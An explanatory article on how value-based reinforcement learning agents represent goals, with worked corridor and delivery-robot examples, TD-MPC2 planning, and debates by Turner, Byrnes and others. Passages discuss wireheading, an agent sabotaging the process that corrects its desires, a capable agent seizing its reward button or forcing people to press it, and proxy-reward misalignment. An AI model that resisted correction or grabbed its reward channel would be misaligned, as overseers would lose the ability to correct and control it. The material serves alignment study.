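# How value-based reinforcement learning agents represent goals and revise them when the environment changes

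## Reward, value and the ways an agent can have a goal

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward. Reward is a number that the agent receives after each action. It is often zero for long stretches, which makes it a poor guide to what to do next. Value-based agents therefore estimate how much reward will follow, sooner or later, from each situation, and choose actions that lead to situations with high estimates. People readily describe such an agent as wanting something. How accurate that description is, and what happens to the apparent goal when the environment changes, depend on what the estimates contain.

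### A corridor of five cells

The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, from Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, reduces this kind of learning to three signals. The agent receives the *state*, a description of its current situation, and chooses an *action*. One step later it receives a *reward* and the next state. The *dynamics* are the probabilities that each action will lead from one state to another. They depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to include anything from the past that affects what happens next. The agent's *policy* maps each state to an action or to a probability for each action.

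Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, works through a world small enough to solve by hand, a column of five cells. The top and bottom cells end the episode. The three cells between them are s1, s2 and s3, counting from the top, and in each the agent can step up or down. Entering the bottom cell gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives 0.

The agent tries to maximize its *return*, the sum of the rewards to come, with later rewards counting for less:

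G = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. One can read it as an assumption that the interaction has a probability of 1 − γ of stopping at the next step. The *state value* V(s) is the return to expect on starting in state s and following the policy. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the return to expect on taking action a in s and following the policy from then on. For an agent that acts as well as possible in the corridor, the action values are:

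| Cell and action | γ = 0 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1, up (ends the episode) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| s1, down | 0 | 0.81 | 1 |
| s2, up | 0 | 0.73 | 1 |
| s2, down | 0 | 0.90 | 1 |
| s3, up | 0 | 0.81 | 1 |
| s3, down (reaches the reward) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With γ = 0, only the next reward counts, so the agent has no reason to prefer either direction in s1 and s2. With γ = 1, both directions look equally good in s2 and s3, since the agent can always turn round and collect the reward later. An intermediate γ gives higher values to states closer to the reward, so an agent that always moves to the higher-valued neighbouring state takes the shortest path to the reward.

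Values belong to a policy as well as to a place. At γ = 0.9, s2 is worth 0.9 to an agent that always steps down, but only about 0.38 to one that flips a coin at every step. Both figures satisfy the *Bellman equation*, which ties the value of a state to the values of its neighbours:

V(s) = E( r + γ V(s′) )

Here s′ is the next state, and E averages over the actions the policy might choose and the states they might lead to. The coin-flipper in s2 has neighbours worth 0.17 and 0.67, so its value there is ½ × 0.9 × 0.17 + ½ × 0.9 × 0.67, or 0.38. For the best possible policy, the equation for action values takes the best next action a′ instead of an average one:

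Q(s, a) = E( r + γ max Q(s′, a′) )

An agent that doesn't know the dynamics can't solve these equations directly, but it can creep towards the solution from experience. Temporal-difference learning does this one step at a time:

V(s) ← V(s) + η ( r + γ V(s′) − V(s) )

The learning rate η sets the size of each correction. The quantity in brackets is the *temporal-difference error*, the gap between the old estimate and a slightly better-informed one. With η = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and every estimate starting at 0, the first step from s3 into the bottom cell gives an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and V(s3) rises to 0.5. On the next run, the step from s2 to s3 has a reward of 0 but an error of 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, so V(s2) rises to 0.225. This increase comes entirely from the estimated value of s3, since stepping out of s2 has never produced a reward.

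Q-learning applies the same correction to action values, using the largest Q in the next state in place of V(s′). An agent with action values can choose the action with the largest value, whereas an agent with only state values must also know where each action leads.

Many agents learn two functions, an actor and a critic. The *actor* is the policy, often a neural network, and it chooses the actions. The *critic* estimates value and, according to *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025), feeds the temporal-difference error back to the actor. When the step down from s2 turns out better than the critic's estimate, as in the update above, the error is positive and training makes the actor more likely to take that step again. An actor can learn from raw returns alone, but these vary so much from run to run that learning is slow, and the critic reduces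 this noise. After training, the critic could be deleted without changing the agent's behaviour, because only the actor chooses actions. Someone looking for a goal in such an agent can therefore look in either the actor or the critic.

The methods described so far are *model-free*, meaning that the agent stores values or a policy and never predicts what its actions will do. A *model-based* agent learns the dynamics, and often the reward too, as a *world model*. It then uses the model to choose actions, either by solving for values inside it or by searching ahead from the current state. The usual reason for learning a model is to reduce the number of interactions with the environment, since model-free methods can need a great many before they find a good policy. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) complain in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that the field struggles to define the two families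 precisely. Some designs fall between them, such as the successor representation, a learned prediction of how often the agent will visit each state.

### Four candidates for the goal

The textbook view is that the corridor agent's goal is its reward. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* states this as the *reward hypothesis*, that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single number received over time. The designer should therefore reward the end and not the means. A chess program should earn reward for winning and never for capturing pieces, or it may learn to capture pieces and lose the game. The chapter also treats the computation of reward as external to the agent, even when it happens inside a robot's body, because the agent must not be able to change it at will. The reward is thus part of the training set-up, and an agent that has stopped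 learning can keep walking down corridors without ever receiving a reward again.

Someone watching the agent would more naturally say its goal is the bottom cell. That cell is a *target state*, a condition of the world that the agent's actions tend to bring about. Reward is a *success metric*, a quantity that grades how well things are going. An agent learns to pursue particular target states by optimizing for a success metric. The distinction between terminal goals (what an agent wants for its own sake) and instrumental goals (what it wants because it leads to something else) is a separate one, since both are target states. Trainers ultimately care about target states, but agents trained on the same metric can learn different ones. This makes goal misgeneralization possible, where an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations.

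A success metric can also be internal to the agent. Its own value estimates, V or Q, still rank states after the reward is gone, and even accurate estimates differ from the reward. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a five-by-five grid in which any move from one special cell earns a reward of 10 and takes the agent to the bottom edge, while any move from another earns 5 and takes it nearer the middle. Bumping into an edge gives a reward of −1. For an agent that moves at random, with γ = 0.9, the first cell has a value of only 8.8, because the agent is then likely to bump into the edge. The second has a value of 5.3, more than its reward, because the agent has a fair chance of reaching a special cell again. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, observe that practitioners often treat states with high reward as end goals and states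 with high value as subgoals. But a value such as 5.3 combines a state's immediate reward with the rewards expected later, and the number alone doesn't separate the two.

The last kind of objective is the one an observer would infer from an agent's actions. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) discusses trained networks that run their own optimization process, which it calls mesa-optimizers. The *mesa-objective* is the objective such a network actively uses. The *behavioural objective* is the one that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from actions to a reward function that would explain them.

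An agent's behaviour rarely points to a single goal. An agent that always steps down the corridor might value the bottom cell, want to avoid the top one, or value moving down for its own sake. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, note that behavioural experiments can identify a goal in principle, but only if the agent sees everything, maximizes its utility optimally and generalizes perfectly, and the observer is free to design new environments for it. They think language-model agents are unlikely to meet these conditions. An agent that lacks the skill to reach a goal can also look as if it doesn't have that goal, and an agent with other goals may behave well when doing so serves them.

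An experiment by Arghal and colleagues shows the difficulty of inferring goals from behaviour, though it used a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, rather than a value-based agent. In text mazes where a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. This behaviour is consistent with a goal of getting keys, but also with confusion about the task. Arghal and colleagues therefore combine behavioural tests with probes, which are small classifiers that read information out of a network's internal activity.

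Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) go further in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, concluding that measures of goal-directedness reflect how well a formal model fits a system and cannot be called objective. They examine a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, under which a decision is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that the hypothesis of optimizing that function predicts it well. If a mouse is looking for cheese in a grid that contains none, every path is equally good for getting cheese, so random wandering fits the hypothesis as well as any other behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues have a partial reply, since their measure gives zero in such a case. A harder problem is how specifically to describe the goal, since the mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Rajcic and Søgaard's conclusion seems right for the inferred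 objective, which is already an observer's description. It is less convincing for the other candidates, because the training reward is in the trainer's code, and an agent that ranks its options by some quantity does so whether or not anyone describes it.

### Different numbers, same goal

Even when that quantity is known, it is hard to tell from it what the agent's goal is. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) explains why, using a distinction from linguistics. The *syntax* of a goal is the form of its representation, in which rewards are the basic units and values combine them across time and possible outcomes. The *semantics* is what the representation means, which Abel and Ho take to be a preference ordering over policies in standard reinforcement learning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two different reward functions mean the same thing if they rank policies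 in the same order.

In reward shaping, a trainer adds a bonus to speed up learning. A bonus for touching the ball, for example, may teach a football-playing agent to tap it over and over. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that a bonus leaves the best behaviour unchanged if it has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for a step from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state. The agent then gains a bonus for progress but loses it by going back, so going round in circles gains nothing. In the corridor at γ = 0.9, suppose Φ is 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for s1, s2 and s3, and 0 for the two end cells. Every step down, including the last, now gives a reward of exactly 0, and every step up gives less than 0. An agent that learns from this reward ends with a value of 0 in every cell and still walks straight down. From any given start, the bonus lowers the value of every policy by the same amount, so the policies keep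 the same ranking.

Adding 1 to every reward looks like a milder change but can do the reverse. In a task that never ends, it would raise all values equally and leave the agent's behaviour unchanged. In the corridor, the episode ends at the bottom, so the agent now does better to pace between s2 and s3 for ever, which is worth 10 at γ = 0.9, than to step down from s3 and collect a final 2. Anyone who takes the states with the highest values in a network to be its goals is relying on the form of the representation, and may well get the goals wrong.

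Rewards cannot express every preference. Suppose an agent alternates between two rooms whatever it does, and the trainer accepts any policy that presses the same button, left or right, in both rooms. A reward that depends only on the current room and button adds up room by room, so left–left beats left–right only if left earns more reward than right in the second room. But right–right beats right–left only if right earns more there, so no such reward can fit the trainer's preference. Abel and Ho cite a theorem to this effect for rewards that depend only on the most recent experience. Abel and colleagues add that such a reward can capture a preference only if the preference obeys five axioms. One axiom requires that any two experiences can be ranked, such as a walk on the beach and eating breakfast.

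Amir and colleagues also treat goals as preferences, but over distributions of experience, and argue that the goal should determine what counts as a state. Someone who only wants to reach the park can group all the routes together, while someone who also wants coffee has to distinguish the routes that pass a café. In typical applications, the designer fixes both the states and the reward in advance.

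### What would count as an explicit goal

An agent might still have a goal in a more literal sense. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a policy as planning towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. The paper gives the example of PlaNet, a model-based agent with a learned reward model. If the reward model has learned robust representations of desirable outcomes, those representations count as goals. A single model-free network could in principle also plan towards such goals, with outcomes, predictions and plans all implicit in its weights and activations.

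Three criteria can make the idea of an explicit goal testable. The goal should be a component that a researcher can locate, such as a table entry, a vector or a group of units. It should represent an outcome. Changing it should make the agent pursue the new outcome competently from many starting points, since a change that only makes the agent perform worse is weak evidence that the component represents a goal.

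This test distinguishes two corridor agents that behave identically. One stores the table of action values. We can locate its numbers, but none of them stands for the bottom cell. If we raise the entry for stepping up from s2, the agent shuttles between s1 and s2 forever. To send it to the top from everywhere, we would have to edit the entries for all three cells. The other agent plans with a world model in which a single entry marks the rewarded cell. If we change that entry from the bottom cell to the top one and let the agent replan, it walks up from wherever it stands.

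Psychologists run a related test on animals, called reward devaluation, which relies only on observing behaviour. In the version Abel and Ho describe, an experimenter moves the water in a maze to a new place. If the rat stops visiting the old place after minimal training, that is evidence of a goal representation; if it keeps going there, the behaviour looks like habit. Abel and Ho regard a goal's ability to combine with new knowledge as perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour. Goals also combine with one another in a way that behaviours don't. For example, a rat might know one route to a large cheese that passes a small blue one, and another that passes a small pink one. Averaging the routes may send it straight to the large cheese, past both small ones. Combining the goals first and then planning gives a path through all three.

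Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside a system will reveal its goal, because different systems can implement the same goal in very different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier given the raw weights did no better than chance at telling which task a network was trained on. This is weak evidence against finding a goal in one particular agent, because the networks were not agents and a researcher who studies a single network can watch its activations and intervene on them. Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that a goal may lie partly outside the system. For example, a mouse may learn to search for cheese while representing only something yellow. Under the three-part test, that mouse would have a goal of finding yellow things, which is probably right, since a yellow block would attract it just as well.

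## How scoring predicted states makes a value function act as a goal

The planning agent in the corridor could search to the end of the episode, so one mark on the rewarded cell was enough to guide it. In larger environments, an agent can predict only a few steps ahead, and most of the plans it considers end well before any reward. To compare these plans, it has to judge the predicted states where they end. Many model-based agents use their value function to score those states, so the value function guides their choice of plan much as a goal would.

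### The decision loop

TD-MPC2, an agent that learns to control simulated robots, is a typical case. As *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) describes this family of agents, an encoder turns each observation into a *latent state*, a list of numbers that summarizes the situation. The world model, made up of a dynamics model and a reward model, works on these latent states. Alongside it, the agent learns an actor and several estimates of action value. Each time it has to act, it goes through a loop:

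1. It draws several hundred candidate plans, each a short sequence of actions. The actor suggests some of them.
2. It runs each plan through the dynamics model to predict the states that would follow.
3. It scores each plan by adding the predicted rewards to the value of the last predicted state, with the usual discount.
4. It draws new candidates close to the best-scoring ones, repeats this a few times, and carries out the first action of the resulting plan. Then it plans again from wherever it is.
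5. During training, it corrects its value estimates by temporal-difference learning, using the rewards and states that actually followed.

For a plan of three steps, the scoring formula in *MODIP* (2026) comes to

score = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + γ³ V(s₃)

where the rewards and the final state s₃ are all predictions. The last term can also be an action value. According to *DPMPC* (2026), some agents even compute the correction in step 5 from plans that they roll out inside the world model, in which case the rewards that train the value function are predictions too.

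Adding the estimated value of the last predicted state lets the agent account for rewards beyond that state. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) contrasts this with PETS, a planner that doesn't add this value. PETS has to predict long sequences to account for distant rewards, and its prediction errors compound over those sequences.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested what the dynamics model of trained TD-MPC2 agents could do alone. They removed the reward model, the actor and the value estimates, and scored each predicted state by its distance from a goal they specified themselves, such as an upright pendulum. On two tasks that involve swinging a pole upright, the stripped-down agents needed to plan 20 to 50 steps ahead to succeed, while the complete agent plans only three steps ahead. With plans of up to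 ten steps, they did little better than random. With the longer plans, stripped-down agents trained on exact physical measurements scored about 900 out of 1,000, as the complete agent does. Those trained on camera images reached only about 550 and 400, because their prediction errors accumulated.

Planning a single step ahead was enough, however, to move a jointed arm to a target, because distance from the target is a good guide in that task. A pendulum has to swing away from the upright position to gain speed, and a learned value can account for such detours. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the value function, because the actor and the reward model were also removed, but it suggests how short-sighted a planner becomes without any learned estimate of what comes after its plan.

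### A delivery and a button

Consider a delivery robot with a discount factor of 0.9 that is comparing two plans, each two steps long. One ends at the customer's door with the parcel, a state that the robot has learned to value at 9. The other ends with its gripper on the button that its trainers use to give it reward. The robot has never pressed this button, so the state still has its starting value of 0. The reward model predicts no reward on the way in either case, so only the final states count:

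| Plan | Predicted rewards | Value of last state | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 0, 0 | 9 | 0.81 × 9 = 7.29 |
| Button, never tried | 0, 0 | 0 | 0.81 × 0 = 0 |
| Button, after one press | 0, 0 | 10 | 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 |

Suppose pressing the button would actually give a reward of 20 and end the episode. The button plan would then have a true return of 0.81 × 20 = 16.2, more than twice the score of the delivery, but the robot's calculation doesn't include this number, so the robot delivers the parcel. It would make the same choice this morning if the trainers had disconnected the reward channel overnight, but it would avoid the door at once if they had changed the stored 9 to −9. The value guides the robot's current choice, and reward can affect only later choices, by changing the value.

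Suppose the robot then presses the button once, perhaps by accident. The temporal-difference error is 20 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 20, so with a learning rate of 0.5, the value of having its gripper on the button rises from 0 to 10. The button plan now scores 8.1, so the robot goes for the button at the next opportunity. Further presses raise the value to 15, then 17.5, approaching 20.

This result depends on the reward and the learning rate. If a press gave a reward of only 12, one press would raise the value to 6 and the robot would go back to its deliveries. A second press would make the two plans equal in value and a third would put the button ahead, but the robot would still prefer deliveries after the first press, so it may never learn that the button is worth more. With the original reward of 20 but a learning rate of 0.1, it takes six presses for the button's value to exceed that of deliveries.

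The reward model also learns from experience, but it is a network that generalizes. If the robot has used similar buttons, the model might already predict a reward of 20 for pressing this one. A three-step plan that includes the press would then score 16.2 before the robot had ever touched the button. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (Byrnes, 2021) assumes that an agent can't evaluate the true reward function on hypothetical situations and has to learn about it by observing the rewards it gives. If a designer instead wrote the true reward function into the planner, reward would steer the choice. The claim that value, not reward, steers choices therefore applies to agents that learn what is rewarding, and it weakens as their predictions generalize better to things they haven't tried.

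### Whether trained agents optimize reward

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues more generally that training probably won't produce agents whose main aim is reward. Such an agent, called a *reward optimizer*, would reliably prefer getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led up to it, such as those that recognize rubbish or move the arm. The robot later learns that the button causes the reward. But training has never strengthened any computation that aims at reward, so this knowledge gives the robot no reason to press the button.

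A note added in 2023 restricts the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust an actor to make actions followed by high reward more likely. These agents don't need to score predicted states. The delivery robot does score them, but it passes over the untried button for much the same reason: an agent can know about a reward without having learned from it.

Convergence theorems seem to contradict this, because they guarantee that some algorithms end up with the policy that earns the most reward. For example, if a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, its value would spread back from state to state until the agent set off to get it. Turner replies that the theorems don't apply to real-world agents, because an agent that tried every action, as the theorems require, would soon destroy itself.

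Training selects for agents that earn a lot of reward, but Turner points out that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the agent gets reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training equally favours seeking reward, the goal and red things. Similarly, evolution selected animals for reproductive success without producing animals that aim at it.

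In the comments on Turner's essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that these motives don't earn equal reward. An agent that understands its situation and picks whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to earn more than one that tries to complete the task, unless reward and task completion coincide perfectly. Lukas Finnveden gave the example of a model that learns from human ratings, which can almost always get slightly higher ratings by working out which action will be rated highest. Byrnes replied that other pressures in training, such as a penalty on complex networks, could still favour a policy that earns slightly less. Richard Ngo added that an agent may learn some other goal before training converges.

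Christiano's objection is strong when training is long and the reward is flawed, because the agent then encounters many situations in which seeking reward yields more reward than doing the task. The objection is weaker for a button that the agent never touches during training, because an opportunity that never comes up can't favour one policy over another.

Jacob Cannell argued that an agent able to foresee how a reward will change it should also foresee the reward itself, and would then pursue it. This difficulty matters more for planning agents. Turner replied that an agent can recognize a vice without understanding its own reward system, and avoid the vice because of how it would change the agent. People did this long before they knew about reward circuits. Whether the delivery robot seeks the reward depends on how its beliefs affect the score. Its dynamics model may correctly predict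 that the button causes reward, but this raises the score only if the reward model or the value function responds to it. If the robot predicts that pressing the button will lead to a future without deliveries, its present value function will probably give that future a low score.

Turner accepts that reward can become a goal, and thinks generally intelligent agents will probably care about it to some extent. An agent that hits the button early in training will become more likely to hit it again, so Turner advises keeping the button away from the agent until the agent can predict what pressing it would do. In the delivery example, one press changed what the robot pursued.

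### An agent and the process that edits its desires

Byrnes had earlier divided a model-based agent into an agent that plans according to its desires and a simple process, which Byrnes calls a little demon, that edits those desires to match the reward. If the agent assigns 10 points to an outcome and the reward turns out to be −5, the demon lowers the desire for that outcome. The demon doesn't understand the world, so it follows rules of thumb, such as changing the desirability of whatever the agent has in mind when the reward is unexpected.

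In a program, the value function and the reward model play the role of the desires, and the learning update plays the role of the demon. Byrnes keeps value estimates separate from reward estimates, as the game-playing program MuZero does, because if they were combined, a sudden drop in value along a plan could mean either that the agent had collected a reward or that its estimates were inconsistent. The system as a whole maximizes reward, but its planner generally aims at something else.

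An agent's desires are about things in its world model. If the agent comes to understand itself, that model may include the reward signal, and the agent may come to desire it. Pursuing reward as an end in itself is called *wireheading*. Byrnes distinguishes a weak drive to wirehead, in which the agent prefers more reward when other things are equal, from a strong one, in which it cares about nothing else. Nearly all people seem to have at most the weak drive.

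Whether an agent comes to want the reward signal itself depends partly on timing. If credit goes mainly to events shortly before a prediction error, the reward signal comes too late to receive much of it. The order of learning also matters, an effect Byrnes calls "finders keepers", because a reward stops causing prediction errors once the agent can predict it. For example, a child learns that sweets are good, and later learns that certain brain signals accompany eating them. By then the sweets already predict the reward, so no error remains to make the brain signals desirable.

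Suppose handing over a parcel gives a reward of 9, and the robot already assigns a value of 9 to the feature "parcel at the door". It then learns to represent "reward counter about to rise" as another feature. The prediction error is 9 − 9 = 0, so the new feature's value stays at 0. If both features had been present from the start and had learned at the same rate, each would have ended up with 4.5. The order in which an agent learns about the world can therefore affect whether its value function assigns value to reward itself.

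Byrnes also suspects that learning may favour simple functions of what the agent senses over abstract ideas such as "my reward signal", but is unsure how this works in the brain. These are reasons to doubt that a strong drive for reward is inevitable, but they don't rule out a weak one. They rest on an analogy with human learning rather than on experiments with artificial agents.

A self-aware agent may also have desires about the process that edits its desires. Someone who prefers chocolate ice cream may not mind coming to prefer strawberry, but would strongly object to gradually losing their love for their children. Byrnes expects a capable agent to sabotage the editing process by default, because it can see that the edits would stop it from getting what it now wants. The agent might instead come to value the editing itself, which is one aspect of *corrigibility*, an AI's acceptance of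 correction by people.

*Reward button alignment* (Byrnes, 2025) explains how trainers could make an agent want them to press a button. The agent has to experience a few presses, because hearing about the button doesn't update its value function. It also has to see each press, so that a visible event reliably comes just before the reward, and any competing rewards have to be weak. An agent that already understands the world should need very few presses, just as one delicious meal is enough to make someone plan a trip back to the restaurant. If the trainers instead hide the button and pause the agent while they decide on a score, Byrnes expects the credit to go to the action, so that the agent finds sending a good email satisfying in itself, even if the reward is the same.

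Wanting the button pressed is still different from wanting reward. An agent that wants the button pressed would have no particular wish to break open the wall and short-circuit the wire, at least until it had tried doing so. Byrnes claims only that trainers can make an agent want the button pressed, which he sees as consistent with Turner's denial that every agent will come to want this. Byrnes also calls the scheme a terrible plan, because a sufficiently capable agent would try to seize the button.

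Further learning can correct some mistaken desires. Suppose the robot values a similar-looking but disconnected button at 10. Each press gives no reward, so the button's value falls to 5, then to 2.5. An agent that no longer learns would keep pressing. An agent that does learn still chooses each plan before it sees the result, so learning comes too late if the plan is irreversible. For the same reason, Byrnes finds it hard to predict what a powerful agent that wanted its button pressed would do. It might force people to press the button, or it might build a robot to press it.

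### The critic as a place to read and edit goals

If learned values steer plans, they may also be a convenient place to intervene. In *Human preferences as RL critic values*, Herd (2023) proposes that human preferences are largely the output of a critic in the brain. In a hungry mouse that sees a red light three seconds before each food pellet, dopamine begins to rise at the light and stops rising at the pellet. If food follows the light only half the time, the response to the light is about half as large. Other studies have found similar signals in people who receive money or social approval.

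Herd extends this to abstractions, proposing that the concept of freedom triggers dopamine in someone who values freedom. This is a large step from red lights and pellets, and Herd acknowledges that none of the evidence demonstrates it directly. If the critic responded to the thought of freedom alone, people could reward themselves by daydreaming, so it would have to distinguish imagining freedom from having a plan likely to bring it about.

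Developers could apply this to AI by prompting a system to think about human flourishing and then strengthening every connection from the active concepts to the critic. The critic would then give high scores to plans that the system predicted would lead to human flourishing. Herd doesn't think this would solve alignment, because someone would still have to decide what to ask for and identify the right concepts inside the network, and the values could drift later.

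A commenter on Herd's proposal objected that heroin would greatly excite most people's reward systems, yet they don't prefer it. The commenter concluded that much of what people want is a learned disposition held in the actor, so reward circuitry removed from a brain wouldn't contain enough information to recover the person's values. Herd answered that the critic trained the actor and still controls it, apart from errors in generalization. The critic also evaluates the outcomes that people imagine before they act, including withdrawal and the life of an addict.

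The heroin example seems to conflate true reward with learned value, which the delivery robot example keeps separate. The untried button's true reward was 20, but its learned value was 0. A critic that has never experienced heroin may likewise give it a low value, in which case the person's reluctance needn't come from the actor. The reply is more convincing about editing. Changing a value changes the next choice of an agent that scores plans with its critic, but if the actor chooses alone, the same edit doesn't affect choices until further training passes it on to the actor. Researchers have observed actors and critics that disagree. Even a planning agent can choose only among plans that its actor helps to generate.

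Byrnes describes a design that would make such edits easier. The agent learns to make perhaps dozens of separate assessments of each plan, such as how likely the plan is to lead to eating a lot, and a simple weighted formula combines them into one score. In an animal, hunger could raise the weight on eating and a full stomach could make it negative, without more trial and error. Supervisors could similarly change an AI's motivation immediately by changing a weight, although Byrnes has no specific plan for choosing the assessments.

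### Where an agent's values lie

Philosophers who use reinforcement learning as a model of human motivation disagree about which part of the model, if any, corresponds to what a person values. One answer is reward. Another is action value, which would explain why people value ordering an ice cream even though the pleasure comes later. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz (2024) argues that both answers are incomplete, because values can also lie in how an agent divides the world into states and options.

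Aronowitz gives the example of Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. Masha no longer cares about the rule that separates meat from dairy, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy. If she had asked whether to have something spicy, she might have eaten a different meal. Aronowitz argues that people can't recompute such divisions every time their values change, because this would take too much effort and be risky. The old divisions persist and influence choices, so they count as part of what a person values. One could object that Masha's division is only a habit of thought left over from values she has given up. Aronowitz accepts a similar point about some artificial agents. If a designer fixes the reward first and then picks the most useful set of states for it, the states only reflect the reward. For example, a robot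 that trims the hedges of a maze has to represent their height, while one that walks through the maze needs only a floor plan.

TD-MPC2 falls between Masha and these robots, because it learns its own latent states while it learns to predict reward and value. After the reward changes, some of the old distinctions between states might well remain. A value also can't be more specific than the state it's assigned to. If the delivery robot's states don't distinguish the customer's door from the neighbour's, both doors get the same value of 9.

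De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, thinks the trouble comes from treating reward as both what trains the agent and what the agent aims at. Innate signals, such as those from food or injury, are simple enough to train an animal. But if they were also the aim, science and love would only be ways of producing them, and the best life would consist of pressing a button that produced them. Acquired goals, such as the happiness of one's children, are more plausible aims, but then something else has to explain how people learn them. De Font-Reaulx proposes that the mind tries to estimate and pursue a hidden quantity, *basic value*, and that reward signals are evidence about it, as light on the retina is evidence about distance. Other evidence also affects the estimate, so reading "600 calories" on a doughnut can make someone want it less.

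On this view, a reward of 20 from the robot's own button is misleading evidence, and a rational agent would ignore it once it knew the source. Ordinary temporal-difference learning doesn't do this. De Font-Reaulx notes that it can converge on basic value if the signals are right on average, but not if they mislead systematically, as when sugar produces the signal but basic value depends on healthy eating. The delivery robot treated the 20 as accurate and raised its estimate to 10. To discount the reward, the robot would need to model where its reward signals come from and use that model when updating its values.

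## Why a value mixes ends with means

A learned value can mislead even when every reward behind it is accurate, because it doesn't show why a state is worth reaching. People's choices can be hard to interpret for the same reason. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If Alice enjoys vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often, but if she dislikes them and eats them only for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream.

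### Two parts of one number

The Bellman equation has the same ambiguity. With the policy and the dynamics written out, it becomes

V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s, a) V(s′) ]

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, P(s′|s, a) is the probability that a leads to s′, and r(s, a) is the expected reward for that step. The first term in the brackets is the reward the agent gets now. The second is the state's value as a means to later reward.

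In the corridor at γ = 0.9, the 1 stored for s3 is all immediate reward, while the 0.9 stored for s2 comes entirely from the second term.

The second term contains both π and P, so it is correct only for a particular policy in a particular environment. The coin-flipper's policy cut the value of s2 to 0.38, and the dynamics matter just as much. If someone builds a wall between s2 and s3, s2 no longer leads to any reward and its true value drops to 0, although the reward for reaching the bottom cell is still 1. The agent's stored value of 0.9 is then out of date until the agent relearns it. Changing the routes to an end can therefore make a means worthless without changing the worth of the end.

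### Counting a forecast once

The delivery robot could safely add a value to each plan's score because it added only one, to stand for the rewards after the plan ended. In the corridor, a two-step plan from s1 to s3 earns no reward, so its score is 0.81 × V(s3), or 0.81. If the agent plans one step further, into the bottom cell, the score is still 0.81, but it now comes from a predicted reward instead of V(s3).

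Suppose a designer instead rewards the agent with the value of every cell it enters, on top of the true reward. The walk down from s1 now earns 0.9 for entering s2, 0.9 × 1 for s3 and 0.81 × 1 for the bottom cell. The total of 2.61 counts the same single reward three times. The agent can also do better by never finishing, because pacing between s3 and s2 for ever is worth about 9.5, while stepping down from s3 is worth 1. The agent would keep earning the values of s2 and s3, which are forecasts of a reward that it never reaches because it is pacing.

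### The three-state example

Marklund and colleagues study milder versions of this mistake. They call a proxy reward function r̂ a *conflation* of reward and value if it is a weighted mix of the two:

c r̂ + k = (1 − β) r + β V*

Here r is the reward function that expresses what the person wants for its own sake, and V* is the value of each state under the best policy. The weight β (0 < β ≤ 1) is the degree of conflation. The constants c > 0 and k rescale and shift r̂, which doesn't change the ranking of policies here. The tasks never end, and Marklund and colleagues rank policies by average reward per step, so V* measures how much more reward than average the agent can expect after starting in a given state.

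Their example has three states and two actions, *move* and *stay*:

- The *common state* has a reward of 0. Moving takes the agent to the instrumental state with a small probability ε, and otherwise leaves it where it is.
- The *instrumental state* has a reward of −1. Moving always leads to the terminal state.
- The *terminal state* has a large reward, M. The agent can't remain there and returns to the common state.

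Staying keeps the agent in the common or the instrumental state for as long as it likes.

Suppose M = 100, ε = 0.01, and the proxy is correct except that it gives 5 instead of −1 in the instrumental state. An agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state and then one step in each of the others, so a full cycle averages 102 steps.

| Policy | True reward per step | Proxy reward per step |
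|---|---|---|
| Always move | 99 ÷ 102 = 0.97 | 105 ÷ 102 = 1.03 |
| Move to the instrumental state and stay there | −1 | 5 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |

An agent that maximizes the proxy settles in the instrumental state. It receives a true reward of −1 at every step and never collects the 100 that would make up for it. Its average true reward is −1, the lowest any policy can have, so Marklund and colleagues call this outcome severe misalignment.

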